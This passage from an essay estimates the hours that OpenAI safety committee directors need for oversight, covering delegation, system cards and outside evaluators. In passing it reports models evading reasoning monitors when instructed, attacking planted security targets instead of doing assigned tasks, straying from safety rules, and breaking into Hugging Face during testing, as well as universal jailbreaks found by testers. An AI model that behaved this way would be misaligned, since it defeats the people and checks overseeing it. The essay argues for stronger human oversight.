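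The estimate fits Anthropic less well, because the two members of its safety committee can't divide the work as easily as five could. They may also have more to read. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi calls OpenAI's card for that model a light read by his standards, because it lacks a lot of what Anthropic's cards contain.

### The assumption that matters most

The next table starts from the committee member's middle case of 543 hours and changes one row at a time to its low or high value.

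| Assumption changed | Total with the low value | Total with the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per incident, 10 to 60 | 483 | 683 |
| Hours deciding on each release, 4 to 24 | 495 | 615 |
| Total briefing hours, 20 to 120 | 503 | 603 |
| Serious incidents a year, 2 to 6 | 493 | 593 |
| Hours with staff and outside evaluators, 6 to 96 | 513 | 603 |
| Major releases a year, 4 to 8 | 508 | 578 |
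| Pages read per release, 45 to 220 | 524 | 576 |
| Pages read per hour, 30 to 10 | 532 | 576 |

The hours per incident affect the total most, changing it by 200 hours. This is partly because the range is so wide, from 10 hours to 60, but a wide range seems right given so little evidence. OpenAI hasn't said how many hours its directors spent on the Hugging Face break-in. Publishing even a rough average would narrow the estimate more than publishing a page count for every system card.

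A committee member who reads every page of six system cards, at a fairly slow 20 pages an hour, needs 33 hours a year. Most of the work is follow-up, such as asking for another test, waiting for the result and deciding whether it is good enough.

The work also arrives unevenly over the year. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra, decided against releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, and had to deal with at least three incidents. At the middle values, three release decisions and the reading for them would take a committee member about 53 hours, and three incidents would take another 75. A quarter of the year's routine work, briefings and staff time would add about 85. The total for the quarter is about 212 hours, or 16 a week, compared with just over ten a week for the full year. If each incident took 60 hours instead of 25, the committee member would need about 24 hours a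 week.

A safety committee needs members who can clear their diaries at short notice. A director who has every Friday free could supply more than 400 hours a year and still be unavailable on the evening of an urgent decision. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities one night and published it the next day. A monthly committee meeting would probably have come too late to influence that decision, although the committee could have reviewed it afterwards.

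### How much directors can delegate

One objection to these estimates is that directors aren't supposed to do all this work themselves, and Delaware law lets them rely in good faith on others. Directors won't rerun the tests on a model, and most would learn little from trying. If managers, specialists and a committee do their jobs, the rest of the board might need only a good summary.

Delegating to a committee saves a lot of time. In the middle case, a committee member spends 301 hours a year on safety work and an ordinary director spends 76. Suppose five of OpenAI's ten outside directors sit on the committee. Together, the ten would spend 1,885 hours a year on safety work, compared with 3,010 if they all did a committee member's share. The committee can also divide the work among its members. The GPT-5.6 card has separate chapters of about 11 pages each on biological and chemical capabilities,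 cyber capabilities and the ability to improve AI systems, so each could go to the member who knows the subject best.

Expertise also saves time. An expert might read 30 pages an hour instead of 20, but in the middle case that saves only 11 hours a year. The larger saving is probably in meetings, because a specialist may start with a question that a non-specialist would reach only after several calls.

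Management's summaries can save directors time on subjects where they already have good reason to trust managers' judgement. But part of the committee's job is to check whether managers have judged the risks correctly and reported them fairly. If the committee relies on managers to tell it which results are important, it is trusting part of the judgement it is supposed to check.

The GPT-5.6 card, for example, opens with a list of the six most important things to know. One is that testing was more intensive than for any earlier release, that outside testers looked for gaps, and that OpenAI fixes weaknesses as people report them. The list omits a result reported on page 77. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing so far. A universal jailbreak is a way around the safeguards that works for many different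 forbidden requests. The testers often developed theirs within hours. OpenAI had worked to fix the ones they reported, but the testers expected further testing to find more.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, and the committee may have had a full briefing on it. But a director who read only the opening would have been more reassured than one who reached page 77. In the middle case, reading 45 pages per release instead of 110 saves a committee member about 20 hours a year, less than 4% of the total. That seems too small a saving to justify the shorter reading, given that the company needs the committee members' approval.

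OpenAI was more forthcoming in its summary for Astra, which it put at the start of the system card and also published separately as *Safety overview* (2026). One of the seven points in the card's version is that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. The company watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out while it works, and Astra is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. The PDF version of the card devotes about 27 pages to the subject, but a director who read only the summary would at least have known to ask about it.

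Even a complete and candid report from managers can look different next to someone else's evidence. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks alongside planted security targets that they could attack instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after the targets in 56% of tests that simulated the benchmark environment, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI published a study in which Astra strayed from safety rules more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, according to AFP's report in Thanh Niên.

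Both findings could be correct, because a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. Directors then have to decide which test better matches how people will use the model, which they can do only if they have seen both. The PDF of the Astra card includes about two pages on alignment tests by AISI, starting on page 41. A committee member who read that far could have asked AISI's staff about their results before the release.

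Documents also change after the decision they support. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after the release to explain more clearly how its alignment tests related to training and what they could not show. Finding no failures in the tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere. Later in September, OpenAI corrected some health scores that came from misconfigured tests. These corrections are a sign of care, but a committee that considers a model only once will not see them.

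#### Independent sources and staff

The committee could add a safeguard in little time by hearing from outside evaluators directly, without managers choosing what to pass on. For example, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes tests the group ran with OpenAI's biological-risk content filters switched off, and finds the model highly capable on all of the group's biology benchmarks. Two hours with SecureBio's researchers might be more useful to a director than another presentation by the company. The 36 hours for staff and outside evaluators in the middle estimate would allow for several such meetings a year.

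The committee could also have its own staff. Two full-time specialists would work about 4,000 hours a year, more than twice the 1,885 hours the directors would spend on safety in the middle case. They could read everything, follow up on corrections and tell directors where the specialists disagree.

Under the California memorandum, the company must give OpenAI's nonprofit reasonable access to employees, research and models free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what the nonprofit needs if the two disagree. That access would help, but neither attorney general's terms mention staff who answer only to the committee. Employees lent by the company may know the models better than anyone else, but their promotions probably depend on the managers whose work they would be checking. Using both would be best, with company employees explaining the tests and the committee's own staff deciding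 which questions to ask.

### What longer hours would not supply

Even a director with 1,000 hours to spare needs somebody to tell them what is going on. In 2022 OpenAI's board reportedly learned from Twitter that the company had released ChatGPT. More time would not have helped directors prepare for a decision they didn't know about. Kolter now has access to the information the board receives, which should make a similar surprise much less likely. But that access covers only what managers send to the board. If they overlook a warning or decide that it isn't serious enough to report, he may never see it.

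Directors also need the authority to act on what they learn. Each hour OpenAI's committee spends on oversight probably accomplishes more now than it did in May 2024, when the committee could only advise the full board. But if the committee can stop a release and not a training run, it may have little control over a model that becomes dangerous before release. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face. Longer meetings wouldn't give the committee that control, but a sentence in the contract between the nonprofit and the company might.

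Finally, directors have to be willing to object. Robert Weissman, a critic of the restructuring, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The challenge is fair but not conclusive, because a board can get its way in private, and managers may drop a plan because they expect the committee to refuse it.

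In 2026 OpenAI paused training and gave up a planned release, as a cautious board would want, but its public explanations don't show whether directors insisted on this, agreed to it or heard about it afterwards, so these events don't settle the matter. A committee member who has read all 80 pages and spoken to the evaluators is better placed to refuse than one who has skimmed the summary, and may find it easier to do so in front of a confident chief executive. That is a good reason to want the extra hours, but a director who would never vote against management would approve the same models even with 1,186 of them.
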